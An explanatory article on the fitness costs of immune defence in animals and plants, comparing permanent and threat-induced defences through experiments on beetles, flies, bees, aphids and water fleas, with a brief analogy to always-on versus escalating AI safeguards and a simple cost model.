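# The costs of immune defence, and when protection should be permanent or switched on by a threat

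## Permanent and switched-on defences, and two kinds of cost

Immune defence is how an organism keeps parasites out of its body and kills those that get in. Evolutionary biologists use "parasite" broadly, to include viruses, bacteria, fungi, worms and the small wasps that lay their eggs inside other insects. Plants have parasites too, and must also defend themselves against animals that eat their leaves and roots. Defence takes energy and materials that could otherwise go into growth or offspring, and some of it injures the organism itself. Organisms usually have both constitutive defences, which are active all the time, and induced defences, which switch on or increase greatly only after the organism detects a threat.

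### A beetle and some plants

The mealworm beetle, *Tenebrio molitor*, has both permanent and switched-on defences. Its hard outer covering keeps most microbes out. If bacteria enter through a wound, blood cells that are already circulating engulf them, and enzymes already in the blood set off a reaction that produces toxic forms of oxygen and melanin, a dark pigment. Antimicrobial peptides, short protein chains that kill bacteria or limit their growth, appear several hours later. The beetle makes them largely in its fat body, an organ roughly equivalent to a liver. *Inducible Defenses Stay Up Late* (Johnston, Makarova and Rolff, 2014) describes an earlier experiment in which beetles cleared most of an injected dose of *Staphylococcus aureus* within one hour, whereas induced antimicrobial activity appeared only after six hours and peaked at about day four. This timing suggests that the permanent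 defences kill most of the bacteria, while the peptides act against the survivors and limit persistent infections.

Permanent and switched-on defences are less distinct than their definitions suggest. When Johnston and colleagues injected beetles with dead bacteria and followed gene activity for a week, genes for engulfing microbes and making melanin also became more active, though only briefly, while the antimicrobial peptide genes remained more active for at least seven days. *Constitutive activation of cellular immunity underlies the evolution of resistance to infection* notes that uninfected animals already make some antimicrobial peptides. Infection increases the amount, in insects from almost nothing to micromolar concentrations, according to *Insect-pathogen crosstalk and the cellular-molecular mechanisms of insect immunity*. The two terms therefore describe how active a defence is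 before and after an attack, and the same molecule can fall under both.

Cabbages and mustards carry glucosinolates, sulphur compounds that do little harm until they meet an enzyme called myrosinase. The plant stores the two apart. When a caterpillar's bite breaks the compartments open, the enzyme turns the glucosinolates into sharp-tasting toxins. This still counts as constitutive defence, because the plant had made both ingredients before any caterpillar arrived. By contrast, common ragweed produces more of three small defensive molecules after herbivores chew it, in proportion to the damage, as Bass explains in *Cutting the defense budget* (2025), a commentary on experiments by Wan and colleagues. *The Cellular and Subcellular Organization of the Glucosinolate–Myrosinase System* sets out the terms botanists use for the same distinction in antimicrobial chemicals. Phytoanticipins are in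 the plant before the microbe arrives, while phytoalexins are compounds the plant makes at the site of an infection once it has begun.

### Why there must be a cost

Biologists measure the cost of a defence in fitness, an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Calories and protein matter only insofar as they change fitness. In a trade-off, more of one useful trait means less of another. For example, a fly larva that turns more of its food into blood cells has less left for growth. Lazzaro (2015), in *Adenosine Signaling and the Energetic Costs of Induced Immunity*, recalls the "Darwinian demon", an imaginary creature that can breed from birth, lives for ever and has endless young. Trade-offs prevent such a creature from existing.

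If a defence had no cost, an animal with more of it would do better when parasites attacked and no worse when they didn't. Natural selection would push the defence to its maximum and keep it there. An animal that turned it down would gain nothing and would be vulnerable until the defence was back up. Lazzaro infers that running an immune system must have a cost, because immune systems do switch on and off. McKean, Yourth and colleagues (2008), in *The evolutionary costs of immunological maintenance and deployment*, reason the same way and say it would be "troubling" to find no cost of use.

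The argument implies that the defence has a cost, but not how large it is. Where attacks are rare, a tiny saving might add up enough over the long periods between them to favour a defence that can be switched off.

The second clue, that so many individuals are poorly defended, is more ambiguous. Vorburger, Ganesanandamoorthy and Kwiatkowski (2013), in *Comparing constitutive and induced costs of symbiont-conferred resistance to parasitoids in aphids*, use a survey in Switzerland and France to estimate that about half of black bean aphids carry *Hamiltonella defensa*, a bacterium that lives inside the aphid and kills the young of parasitic wasps. If carrying it had no cost, nearly every aphid should have it. But Sadd and Schmid-Hempel, in *Principles of ecological immunology*, give equal space to another reason why resistance might fail to spread. A gene that protects against one type of parasite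 may do nothing against another, and the parasites also evolve, so no single gene takes over. They expect both processes to be at work, and suggest that the second is also a cost, because the animal gives up resistance to other parasites. Still, the fact that some animals are badly defended does not prove that better defence would have used up energy or reduced their number of offspring, so those costs have to be measured.

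If immune defence has real costs, the best defence is generally weaker than the strongest possible one. Sadd and Schmid-Hempel define the optimal immune defence as the mix and strength of responses that gives the highest fitness after accounting for both costs and benefits. An organism is at this optimum when a little more protection would lose it as many offspring as it would save. The optimum depends on how common parasites are and how harmful they are, so there is no reason to expect one level of defence to suit every population.

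### Maintenance and activation, bodies and genes

A defence's maintenance cost is the resources an organism uses to have it, even if no attack ever comes. It covers growing the organs, keeping the blood cells alive, renewing the standing stock of peptides and watching for intruders. The activation cost, which many biologists call the "deployment" cost, arises each time the organism uses the defence, and it includes the damage that the response does to the organism's own tissue. An induced defence has both costs, so the two kinds of cost do not correspond to constitutive and induced defence. Its sensors and signalling pathways need upkeep even in seasons with no infection, so switching the defence off saves only the activation cost.

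McKean and colleagues combine this distinction with a second one, between physiological and evolutionary costs. A physiological cost occurs within an individual, as when an animal fighting an infection lays fewer eggs. An evolutionary cost is genetic, and researchers look for it as a negative genetic correlation. They measure many families and check whether those with the highest average resistance lay, say, the fewest eggs on average. Such a correlation slows evolution, because selection for resistance also reduces fertility. Physiological costs need not have this effect. If every family lost the same number of eggs to each infection, there would be no differences between families for selection to act on.

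Lazzaro compares two sets of experiments on fruit flies and the wasps that parasitise them. The wasp *Leptopilina boulardi* lays its egg inside a fruit fly larva, which tries to smother the egg in blood cells. When experimenters bred flies for resistance to such wasps, the descendants evolved permanently higher counts of blood cells, and their larvae competed poorly when food was short, even if no wasps were present. This was a maintenance cost, and an evolutionary one. Bajgar and colleagues (2015) instead infected ordinary larvae, and found that sugar was diverted from growth to the organ that makes blood cells. The infected larvae developed 15% more slowly, a physiological cost of activation that uninfected larvae did not have. Lazzaro adds that a mutation that left the sugar-diverting signal on all the time would turn this physiological cost of activation into an evolutionary cost of maintenance.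 When he wrote, it was not known whether resistant flies evolve this way.

Some researchers divide these costs differently. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna*, a paper on water fleas, treats constitutive costs as genetic and induced costs as physiological, which merges the two distinctions. Sadd and Schmid-Hempel group maintenance and activation together as "usage costs" and keep evolutionary costs separate. The four-way division seems more useful, because maintaining a defence can burden an individual animal's body, and families can differ in how much an immune response burdens them.

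### What each experiment can detect

No single experiment detects all of these costs, and much of the apparent disagreement in the field may come from comparing studies that tested for different ones.

| Experiment | Cost it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Compare many families: resistance against number of offspring without infection | Maintenance (evolutionary) | Costs that appear only in conditions nobody tested |
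| Breed for resistance, then test the descendants without parasites | Maintenance (evolutionary) | Whether wild populations would evolve the same way |
| Make individuals work harder, for instance by mating more, and measure their immune function | Maintenance (physiological) | Whether the trade-off has a genetic basis |
| Inject dead microbes into some individuals, prick others with a sterile needle, leave the rest alone | Activation (physiological) | Whether families differ in the cost |
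| Give the same injections to many families | Activation (evolutionary) | Differences too small for the sample |
| Take genetically identical animals with and without one defence, and expose some of each to attack | Maintenance and activation of that defence | Whether other genotypes pay the same |

McKean and colleagues combined several of these designs in a single study of 40 fruit fly families and nearly 900,000 offspring. They ran half the study on flies with a limited supply of yeast, their main food for making eggs, and half on flies with unlimited yeast. On limited yeast, the families that were better at holding down a bacterial infection tended to produce fewer offspring when healthy (a correlation of −0.44). On unlimited yeast there was almost no correlation (0.07), so a study of well-fed flies alone would have missed this trade-off.

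To measure the cost of activation, they compared flies that received live bacteria, dead bacteria, a sterile needle or nothing. Dead bacteria set off the immune response without causing disease, and the sterile needle shows how much of the harm comes from the wound alone. In the hungrier flies, the needle alone reduced offspring about as much as the bacteria did, so the experiment could not separate the cost of fighting bacteria from the cost of being wounded. The families also did not clearly differ in how much an injection reduced their number of offspring.

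Simply observing animals in the wild is riskier still. Tieleman (2018), in *Understanding immune function as a pace of life trait requires environmental context*, notes the classical difficulty that individuals differ in how much food they get as well as in how they divide it. A bird with a rich territory can support both a stronger immune system and a larger brood than a bird with a poor one, so the two traits rise together across the population even though each bird faces a trade-off between them.

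The aphids get around several of these problems. Vorburger and colleagues took one clone of black bean aphid, put the protective bacterium into some of its members, and let wasps sting part of each group once. Write W for the average number of offspring over a lifetime, and let "attacked" mean stung but not killed by the wasp's young. The comparison then comes to this:

- Maintenance cost = W(without bacterium, unattacked) − W(with bacterium, unattacked)
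- Activation cost = [W(with, unattacked) − W(with, attacked)] − [W(without, unattacked) − W(without, attacked)]

The last bracket removes the harm of the sting itself and the cost of any defence the aphid mounts unaided, leaving the extra cost of using the bacterium. The maintenance cost was clear, since protected aphids died younger and had fewer offspring than unprotected ones when no wasp attacked. The activation cost was negative. Protected aphids that survived a sting later had more offspring than protected aphids that no wasp had touched, which the experimenters had not expected. They caution that repeated attacks might have produced a different result. The bacterium also provides this defence, so the experiment gives little evidence about the cost of an aphid's own immune response.

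### Where the question came from

In the 1970s, plant ecologists were asking what defence costs a plant. Bass traces one strand of this work to Paul Feeny, who in 1976 separated small toxins, which specialist insects can overcome, from bulky compounds such as tannins, which cost the plant more and are harder to overcome. Optimal defence theory, which relates a plant's defences to the value of each tissue, its risk of attack and the cost of defending it, dates from the same decade.

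Animal researchers took it up some twenty years later. Immunologists had studied the vertebrate immune system in great detail, mostly in laboratory animals under controlled conditions, but Tieleman recalls that in the early 1990s almost nothing was known about how immune function varied among wild animals. Information on birds came largely from zoos and poultry. Ecologists wanted to know what it took to stay healthy, rather than how to cure a sick animal as doctors and vets did, and had to develop their own tests. *Ecological immunology* (Sheldon and Verhulst, 1996) gave the new field its programme, which was to treat an animal's immune response as something that natural selection optimises against other demands on the body. The approach began mainly with birds and soon spread to insects, which have proved easier to breed and infect in large numbers. It has critics within the field, including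 Tieleman, who concludes after some 25 years of bird studies that immune function does not vary consistently with reproduction and lifespan across species. Tieleman wants researchers to study the parasites in each environment, and so the benefits of defence, as closely as they have studied its costs.

Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar choice. They can use an always-on safeguard, which applies to every request, user or model, such as a second system that checks each answer before it goes out. Even when nobody is attempting anything harmful, this adds to what AI researchers call the alignment tax, the performance, money or time lost by using a safe system instead of a less safe one. Or developers can use an escalating safeguard, which they add or tighten only when a warning sign appears, such as a suspicious request or a test that reveals a dangerous new ability. This may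 lower the tax when there is no threat, but it relies on a warning that somebody notices soon enough to act on.

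## What immune defence costs animals

Most worker bumblebees in the wild carry some parasite, yet they forage and behave as usual, so the immune defence that keeps their infections down seems to cost them nothing. In *Survival for Immunity*, Moret and Schmid-Hempel (2000) tested whether activating this defence has a hidden cost. They injected some bees with lipopolysaccharide, a molecule from the surface of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* that insect immune systems recognise, and others with sterile latex beads about the size of bacteria, which blood cells engulf. Both set off an immune response but could not make a bee ill. Control bees were injected with salt solution, so that all the bees had the same wound. Every bee could drink sugar water for an hour after the injection, and then the food was taken away.

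The starved control bees lived for 20.8 hours on average. At any given moment, a starved bee that had received beads was 1.56 times as likely to die as a control bee, and one that had received lipopolysaccharide was about 1.75 times as likely, at both the low and the high dose. In bees that received both, the two effects added up. Neither trigger had this effect on bees with unlimited sugar water. At least 90% of those bees survived the next three days, even on ten times the dose of lipopolysaccharide or a hundred times as many beads, so neither trigger was poisonous in itself.

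The paper's abstract describes the result as a 50 to 70% reduction in survival. This figure is the increase in the bees' risk of dying from one moment to the next, not the share that the immune response killed, since starvation would have killed all of them anyway. An early death still lowers a worker's fitness, because workers rarely breed and instead pass on their genes by keeping the colony going. Starvation is plausible for this species, since a spell of rain or cold can stop a colony from foraging.

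### Small energy bills and high death rates

The most obvious possible cost of immune defence is energy. *Immune response from a resource allocation perspective* (Rauw, 2012) reports that each degree Celsius of fever raises an animal's energy use by 7 to 15%, depending on the species. Many immune responses involve little or no fever, however. Researchers usually measure the energy these responses use by recording how much oxygen a resting animal consumes in a sealed chamber, and the increase is often modest. *The energetic cost of mounting an immune response for Pallas's long-tongued bat* (Cabrera-Martínez, Herrera M. and Cruz-Neto, 2018) cites rises of only 5 to 15% in several birds, though other measurements range more widely.

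| Animal | What set off the response | Rise in resting metabolism | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great tit | Red blood cells from sheep | Nearly 9% | Rauw |
| Marsh tit nestling | Fleas | 17% | Rauw |
| House sparrow | A plant protein that stimulates immune cells | 29% | Rauw |
| Cabbage white butterfly pupa | A nylon implant | Nearly 8% | Rauw |
| House sparrow | Lipopolysaccharide | None to about 40% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
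| Zebra finch | Lipopolysaccharide | None to about 14% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
| House mouse | Lipopolysaccharide | None | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |
| Fish-eating bat (*Myotis vivesi*) | Lipopolysaccharide | 185% | Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues |

Results for house sparrows alone cover the range from nothing to 40%, so a good part of this variation probably comes from method. Doses differed fiftyfold between the lipopolysaccharide studies, and some researchers took a single reading while others followed the animals for hours. A high peak can also involve little energy overall. When Cabrera-Martínez and colleagues injected seven nectar-feeding bats with lipopolysaccharide, resting metabolism rose by 63% in the first hour, compared with 15% in six bats given salt solution. The difference had gone after about four hours. The whole response used 0.73 kilojoules, or 2% of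 a bat's daily energy use. A bat could make that up by visiting three or four more flowers, on top of the 183 or so it already needs.

Increases in metabolism this small could explain why starved bees died at 1.75 times the normal rate, because those bees were all about to run out of fuel. A bee with sugar water can make up for the faster burning by drinking slightly more. Suppose instead that a starving bee has a fixed reserve and burns it 10% faster. The reserve lasts about 19 hours instead of 20.8. Most control bees died within five hours of the average, and when deaths are bunched so closely, bringing each one forward by two hours greatly raises the risk of death in any given hour. If the bees' survival times follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for such data, a death rate 1.75 times as high corresponds to dying about 2.2 hours sooner. This is a rough reconstruction from the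 published average and its standard error, and Moret and Schmid-Hempel did not measure metabolism.

Energy may not be the only cost of an immune response, or even the main one. In *The Economics of Immunity*, a commentary on the bumblebee experiment, Read and Allen (2000) suggest two reasons why a stressed animal might suffer more from mounting a response. The response might use up something scarce, which could as easily be a rare amino acid as energy. Or it might injure the animal's own tissue, and a stressed animal might be worse at repairing the injury. They mention wild birds that raised fewer and lighter young after receiving a human vaccine against diphtheria and tetanus. Both groups of animals were under stress, since the birds were feeding a brood and the bees were starving, but nobody knew which explanation was right in either case.

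The amino acid idea has some support in physiology. Rauw describes how injured animals break down muscle to supply amino acids for new immune proteins and for healing, a cost that oxygen measurements only partly capture. The injury idea has attracted more research. Immune cells kill microbes partly with reactive oxygen species, the toxic forms of oxygen that also appear in a mealworm beetle's wounds. These can damage the animal's own DNA, fats and proteins. *Coccidian Infection Causes Oxidative Damage in Greenfinches* reports that this explanation was gaining favour because tests of the energy explanation had given conflicting results. *Immune Response in a Wild Bird Is Predicted by Oxidative Status* cites a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found only small energy costs from which animals could recover, so lasting harm would need another cause.

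Yet the same paper reports that the immune response did not cause oxidative stress, in which reactive oxygen overwhelms the body's defences against it. *An immune challenge affects growth dynamics, oxidative stress and survival* did find an effect in wild starling nestlings. *A meta-analysis of impacts of immune response and infection on oxidative status*, which pooled studies of fish, amphibians, reptiles, birds and mammals, found strong changes in chemical markers of oxidative damage and protection, but the direction of the changes varied between studies. The injury explanation is therefore plausible but unproven as a general account, and the drawbacks of immune defence may well differ between species.

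### The price of being ready

The energy used to maintain an immune system is harder to measure with a respirometer, because maintenance is continuous and there is no animal without an immune system for comparison. Rauw cites a study of wild white-footed mice in which maintenance used very little energy but mounting a response used a significant amount. This measurement may understate the resources needed to build the system. In vertebrates, about 95% of developing T cells, the white blood cells that recognise particular parasites, die in the thymus because they fail tests they must pass before release.

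Most evidence on maintenance therefore comes from breeding experiments. Kraaijeveld and Godfray (1997) exposed fruit flies to parasitic wasps and bred from the survivors. According to Lazzaro's summary of this and a similar experiment, the proportion of larvae that survived a wasp attack rose from 1–5% to 40–60% within as few as five generations. The resistant larvae competed poorly for scarce food, and the usual explanation is that their extra blood cells take energy away from growth. But they also fed more slowly, which would put them at a disadvantage even if the extra cells used no energy.

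*Parallel and costly changes to cellular immunity* repeated this kind of selection in three species of fruit fly and measured how the cost depends on food. The experimenters reared larvae from resistant or control populations alongside an equal number from a standard white-eyed strain and counted how many reached adulthood. With plenty of food, resistant and control larvae survived equally well in all three species. With a tenth of the food, survival fell by more than 70% overall, and resistant larvae survived less than half as often as controls in two species and about a third as often in the other.

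Conditions were less harsh for the 40 fruit fly families that McKean and colleagues compared. Flies on limited yeast still gained weight, but they had only 81 offspring in the period measured, against 204 for flies with unlimited yeast. More resistant families tended to have fewer offspring, but only on limited yeast (a correlation of −0.441). Even on that diet, differences in resistance accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in offspring between families, and some families did well on both measures. More food did not make the flies better at controlling the bacteria, whose numbers after infection were nearly the same on both diets.

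Indian meal moth caterpillars live in stored grain and can catch a lethal virus by eating it. Earlier selection experiments produced moths that resisted the virus and grew more slowly, but genes may not fully explain the result, because a parent that has met a parasite can sometimes make its young more resistant without any genetic change. To avoid this problem, Bartlett, Wilfert and Boots (2018), in *A genotypic trade-off between constitutive resistance to viral infection and host growth*, mated brothers with sisters for 30 generations without exposing them to the virus, so that each line drifted at random towards its own fixed set of genes. They then timed the growth of some caterpillars from each line and fed measured doses of virus to others.

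The lines that developed fastest were the most susceptible, with a correlation of −0.976 between development time and susceptibility. Pupal weight did not clearly differ, so the resistant moths developed more slowly but were not clearly smaller. The correlation rests on only five lines, because 20 of the original 25 died out from inbreeding, and its strength is probably partly luck. But its direction is hard to explain by inbreeding, since sickly lines should have both grown slowly and fallen ill easily, the reverse of what happened. Together with the selection experiments, this makes the moth's trade-off one of the best supported in the field.

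### How steeply the cost rises

Most experiments of this kind compare two groups, one with more defence and one with less. They can show that a trade-off exists, but not how the cost changes as protection increases. If costs rise in proportion to protection, an animal can gain a little extra protection by losing a little fertility, but it can't if most of the cost comes with the first small increase.

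Critchlow, Prakash and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the functional form of the trade-off*, set out to plot the trade-off curve in red flour beetles. In insects, a protein called Cactus restrains Toll, one of the main immune signalling pathways. The researchers injected beetles with RNA that reduces production of Cactus, at doses of 0, 2.5, 25 or 250 nanograms. The less Cactus the beetles produced, the more active their antimicrobial peptide genes were, both before an infection and after the infection should have ended. The researchers then infected some of the beetles with a dose of *Bacillus thuringiensis* that would normally kill half of them, and followed others without infecting them.

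Releasing the brake did protect the beetles. Each extra nanogram lowered the risk of death from the infection by about 0.7%. In uninfected beetles, though, each nanogram raised the risk of death by about 0.9%. Treated females also weighed less and laid fewer eggs, and more of the treated beetles had leaky guts, which the experimenters could see because blue dye in the food spread through the body. Even the smallest dose, which raised survival only modestly, cut egg-laying severely. The published curve relating the two is

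y = 1 / (8.1x − 8.1) + 3.0

where y is the median number of eggs a female laid over three days, and x is survival after infection relative to beetles with the brake intact (one divided by their relative risk of death). Taken at face value, beetles with x = 1.05 lay 5.5 eggs, those with x = 1.1 lay 4.2 and those with x = 2 lay 3.1. Nearly all the loss comes at the start, and after that extra resistance costs hardly any more eggs, because there are few left to lose. Critchlow and colleagues call this a steep convex relationship, and point out that models of immune evolution often assume a straight line.

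The most striking part of the curve should be treated with caution. The curve has no finite value at x = 1, where the untreated beetles are, so it describes the shape of the relationship but can't predict egg counts there. It also rests on only four doses. The smallest removed about a quarter of the Cactus messenger RNA, and a dose a hundred times larger removed about a third, so nobody tested the effect of a slight reduction. Cactus also functions in the junctions between nerves and muscles, where losing it does harm unrelated to immunity, and the treated beetles became lethargic before they died. Some of the apparent cost of immune defence may therefore come from losing Cactus elsewhere in the body.

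Results from other immune brakes suggest that the beetle curve shows a relatively large loss for the protection gained. Critchlow and colleagues compare it with results from mosquitoes in which experimenters had disabled a brake on a different immune pathway, called Imd. The mosquitoes' chance of surviving a bacterial infection rose by about 30%, and females laid about 52% fewer eggs. That loss is large, but the mosquitoes gained much more protection relative to their loss than the beetles did.

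Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Resource reallocation under persistent immune activation drives trade-offs*, disabled the equivalent gene, *pirk*, in houseflies, which left the Imd pathway overactive for life. After infection with a dangerous bacterium, 88% of the altered larvae were alive at 48 hours, against 75% of normal ones. Even without infection, altered adults weighed about a quarter less than normal ones and lived for a median of 20 days instead of 27. When both mates carried the mutation, females laid 55% fewer eggs over 24 days. Altered females mated to normal males laid 40% fewer eggs, and normal females mated to altered males laid 19% fewer, so the male's mutation accounted for part of the drop.

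Extra food does not always make up for an immune response. The houseflies ate twice as much as normal flies in a half-hour test and gave off 84% more carbon dioxide, a sign that they were burning far more fuel, but they were still small and laid few eggs. Bumblebees could cover a single brief response by drinking sugar water, but the houseflies' response ran all the time, and eating more evidently could not fully cover it. The cost of an activated defence therefore depends on how long it stays on as well as how strong it is.

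Tang and colleagues then partly suppressed the overactive pathway by feeding the flies RNA that reduced the activity of one of its main genes by 41%. This undid some of the damage, as expected if the immune response was causing it. Adult weight rose by 14% and lifespan by two or three days, but egg-laying rose by only 6%. The small recovery in egg-laying could mean that the 41% reduction was not enough, or that *pirk* also helps reproduction in some way other than restraining immunity. As with the beetles, removing a restraint on immunity is a strong test of whether overactivity is harmful, but it is less informative about the cost of an ordinary immune response.

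### Studies that found little or nothing

Studies do not always find a cost. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* reports five experiments on water fleas and a bacterium that sterilises them and later kills them. The experimenters compared animals that had stayed healthy after exposure to the bacterium's spores with animals that had never been exposed. Any difference should be the cost of having fought off the infection. In the first experiment, with four clones, only one clone suffered, and only at a high dose of the most infectious strain. Exposing animals up to four times instead of once made no difference to their lifespan or number of young. Heat stress did not reveal a cost either. In the two remaining experiments, animals exposed to more spores died sooner, but neither the number nor the size of their broods clearly changed.

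The first three experiments kept food fairly low, so plentiful food does not easily explain why costs were so rare in them. The comparison itself may be part of the reason, because a water flea that stays healthy after exposure may have fought off the bacterium, or the spores may never have established themselves, in which case there was no immune response to cause a cost. Alternatively, the costs may really be negligible here. Resistance in water fleas is often specific to one strain of the bacterium, and a defence that closely matches its target might not need to be strong.

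Findings in other species support the idea that resistance can have a low cost. The same paper describes snails that were still resistant to a parasite more than 100 years after people had carried them beyond its range. Any substantial cost should have led them to lose that resistance. In a freshwater relative of the woodlouse, resisting a parasitic worm was costly in populations that had never met the worm, but seemed to have no cost in populations that had evolved alongside it. *Aphid-encoded variability in susceptibility to a parasitoid* found no loss of fertility or lifespan in the pea aphid lines that best resisted a parasitic wasp. It raises the possibility that resistance has a cost for these aphids only when a wasp attacks, which a comparison of unattacked aphids could not detect.

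The water flea paper also surveys earlier work on arthropods and snails. Of 22 studies that looked for a cost of being resistant when no parasite was present, 12 found one in at least one trait. Of nine that looked for a cost of responding to a challenge, eight found one. Activation costs therefore seem easier to find than maintenance costs. But the survey was not exhaustive, and studies that find a cost may be more likely to be published. A study that measures five traits and finds a cost in only one also counts as having found a cost.

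A larger and more systematic review, *Effects of immune challenge on expression of life-history and immune trait expression* (Nystrand and Dowling, 2020), covers the costs of activating immune defences. It pooled 235 effects from 53 studies of 37 animal species. All the studies compared animals given an immune challenge with controls that were handled the same way but not challenged. On average, a challenge cut the odds of survival to 0.29 times those of the controls. If 80% of controls survived, for example, about 53% of challenged animals would. Reproduction fell by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the uncertainty range nearly included zero. Challenged animals took no longer to grow to adulthood, and their body size did not change.

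The averages combine studies that used live microbes, which could multiply, with studies that used dead microbes or fragments such as lipopolysaccharide. Only the live microbes produced a statistically significant drop in survival or reproduction. Both kinds set off the immune system about equally, so the microbes, rather than the defence, could have caused much of the harm in the pooled figures. Nystrand and Dowling nonetheless conclude that immune responses harm animals even in good conditions, since nearly all the studies kept their animals well fed and unstressed. The results for live microbes can't establish that. The weaker results for dead ones are consistent with those for the bumblebees, which were not detectably worse off after a harmless trigger as long as they had food.

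Results also varied unusually widely across the pooled studies. Depending on the trait, 71 to 97% of the variation came from real differences between studies rather than chance. Females lost more than males in both survival and reproduction, but sex, age and the type of trigger together explained only 11% of the variation in survival effects and 16% in reproduction. About four fifths of the data came from invertebrates, and the analysis left out wasps and fungi, so it has no bearing on the fruit flies bred to resist wasps. An average across such varied studies is a poor guide to how much a given animal will lose.

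### What hides a cost and what imitates one

Extra food is the most common reason for a cost of immune defence to disappear. An animal that can eat more can fuel an immune response without taking anything from growth or eggs, so experiments that provide plenty of food can easily miss the cost. Experiments can also mistake the effects of eating less for the energy cost of an immune response. Many sick animals lose their appetite, and an animal that eats less will lay fewer eggs even if its immune system uses no energy. In McKean and colleagues' experiment, flies that had been injected with dead bacteria or pricked with a sterile needle weighed 2 to 4% less at the end than flies left alone, and the experimenters could not rule out that they had eaten less. Eating less cannot explain the houseflies' losses, because they ate more than normal.

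The cost of an immune response can also fall on an animal's mate. *An immune challenge induces a decline in parental effort and compensation* found that brown boobies, seabirds that raise their chicks in pairs, worked less for their young after an immune challenge, while their mates made up for it. Weighing only the chicks might therefore miss the cost.

Injecting bacteria also wounds an animal, which can make it hard to tell whether the wound or the immune response caused any harm. McKean and colleagues found that bacterial injections cut a fly's offspring over the next 28 hours by 11% on limited food and by 5% on unlimited food. The flies had recovered by 48 hours. On limited food, the wound alone could account for the loss. On unlimited food, the needle alone had no detectable effect but the bacteria did, so the loss came from the immune response.

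But subtracting the effect of the needle can also remove part of the cost of immune defence. A fruit fly responds to a clean wound by making antimicrobial peptides and switching on the enzymes that seal the hole. Both are part of its immune defence, so the needle group also bears some of the activation cost. The dose matters too. In an earlier experiment, Zerofsky and colleagues used a needle dipped in a thick paste of dead bacteria and found a large and lasting fall in egg-laying compared with a clean injection. Flies with a mutation that stopped them making many of the peptides did not show this fall. McKean and colleagues used a far weaker suspension, and suggest that the fly may shut down its response to a small dose before the cost becomes serious.

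Differences in quality between individuals or families can hide a trade-off, as they can among birds with rich and poor territories. McKean and colleagues checked one obvious difference, body weight. Heavier families had more offspring on both diets, so weight might have obscured the relation between resistance and fertility, or even created it. The trade-off on limited food remained after they adjusted for weight, though the families may still have differed in quality in other ways.

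Harmful mutations can also be mistaken for a cost of resistance. When experimenters breed animals for resistance from a small number of survivors, harmful mutations that happen to lie near the resistance genes may spread with them. The descendants then do badly because of these mutations, but resistance appears to be the cause. Repeating the selection in separate populations makes this explanation less likely, which is one reason why the agreement between three species of fruit fly is stronger evidence than the result from any one of them.

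The hardest disagreement to settle is over costs that appear only in harsh conditions. Costs show up most reliably in animals that are hungry, crowded or too hot, and researchers usually say that the stress reveals a cost that was already there. *Successfully resisting a pathogen is rarely costly in Daphnia magna* questions whether costs that appear only under such stress matter much in nature. That depends on how often wild animals face the stress. Hunger is normal for a bumblebee in a wet week, and a fruit fly larva may hatch on fruit that is already crowded. A cost that appears only at a tenth of the normal food supply will affect evolution much more in a species that often goes hungry than in one that seldom does.

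## When permanent defence pays and when switching on pays

Whether an organism does better with a permanent defence or a switched-on one depends mainly on how often attacks come and how much harm an attack does before the switched-on defence takes effect. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how these two factors combine. Biologists' published models use more realistic assumptions.

### A simple comparison of costs

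Divide an organism's life into equal periods, and let p be the chance of an attack in any one of them. An attack costs an undefended organism D. A constitutive defence prevents all of that loss, but it costs c in every period, with or without an attack. An induced defence costs s per period for the upkeep of its sensor. Each attack then adds i, the activation cost, and d, the harm the parasite does during the delay. The average costs per period are:

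- No defence: pD
- Induced defence: s + p(i + d)
- Constitutive defence: c

Constitutive defence is cheaper than induced defence when p is above the switching point

p* = (c − s) / (i + d)

The top of the fraction is what the organism saves by leaving the defence off in a quiet period, and the bottom is what it loses in an attack because the defence was off at the start.

If c = 2, s = 0.2, i = 5, d = 15 and D = 100, then p* is 1.8/20, or 9%. Induced defence is better than no defence when p is above s/(D − i − d), which is 0.2/80, or 0.25%.

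| Chance of attack per period | No defence | Induced defence | Constitutive defence | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.22 | 2 | None |
| 1% | 1 | 0.4 | 2 | Induced |
| 5% | 5 | 1.2 | 2 | Induced |
| 20% | 20 | 4.2 | 2 | Constitutive |

D does not appear in the formula for p*. A deadlier parasite makes some kind of defence worth having at a lower risk of attack, but it favours permanent defence only if it also does more harm during the delay. If d rose from 15 to 35, for instance, p* would fall to 4.5%. The sensor's upkeep, s, affects both ends of the range of risks in which induced defence is best. At s = 1.6 induced defence is never the best option, and the organism should go straight from no defence to permanent defence at a 2% chance of attack.

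The calculation assumes that the trigger never misses a threat or raises a false alarm. Either error would make induced defence less beneficial and so lower p*. The calculation also assumes that the organism uses only one defence, but a mealworm beetle keeps enzymes ready in its blood and makes antimicrobial peptides later.

### Fast parasites and slow responses

Shudo and Iwasa (2001) modelled such combinations in *Inducible defense against pathogens and parasites*. In their model, a host can divide its effort between two responses that differ in how well they suppress the parasite, how much they damage the host and how long they take to become fully effective. The best division minimises the sum of the harm from the parasite, which is proportional to its abundance summed over the whole infection, and the cost of the defence, which is proportional to how active the defence is. Shudo and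 Iwasa proved that there is always exactly one best combination, which may be the early response alone, the late response alone or both.

The host should use the quicker response more when the parasite grows fast, many parasites enter at once, or the other response is much slower. *生体防御* ("Biological defence"), a short summary of the model in Japanese, adds that the quick response can then be the only one worth using, even if it is less effective. The host should wait for the more effective response when the dose is small or the parasite grows slowly. Shudo and Iwasa also compared induced defence with constitutive defence, which they treated as a response with no delay.

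Parasite growth matters so much because it compounds during the delay. In the experiment on mealworm beetles, induced antimicrobial activity appeared six hours after the injection. Bacteria that double every three hours would increase fourfold in that time, and bacteria that double every hour would increase 64-fold. If a beetle is equally likely to meet either, the average increase is 34-fold, whereas bacteria growing at the average of the two rates would increase only 16-fold. Uncertainty about how fast a parasite grows can therefore raise the expected harm during the delay, even if the average growth rate stays the same.

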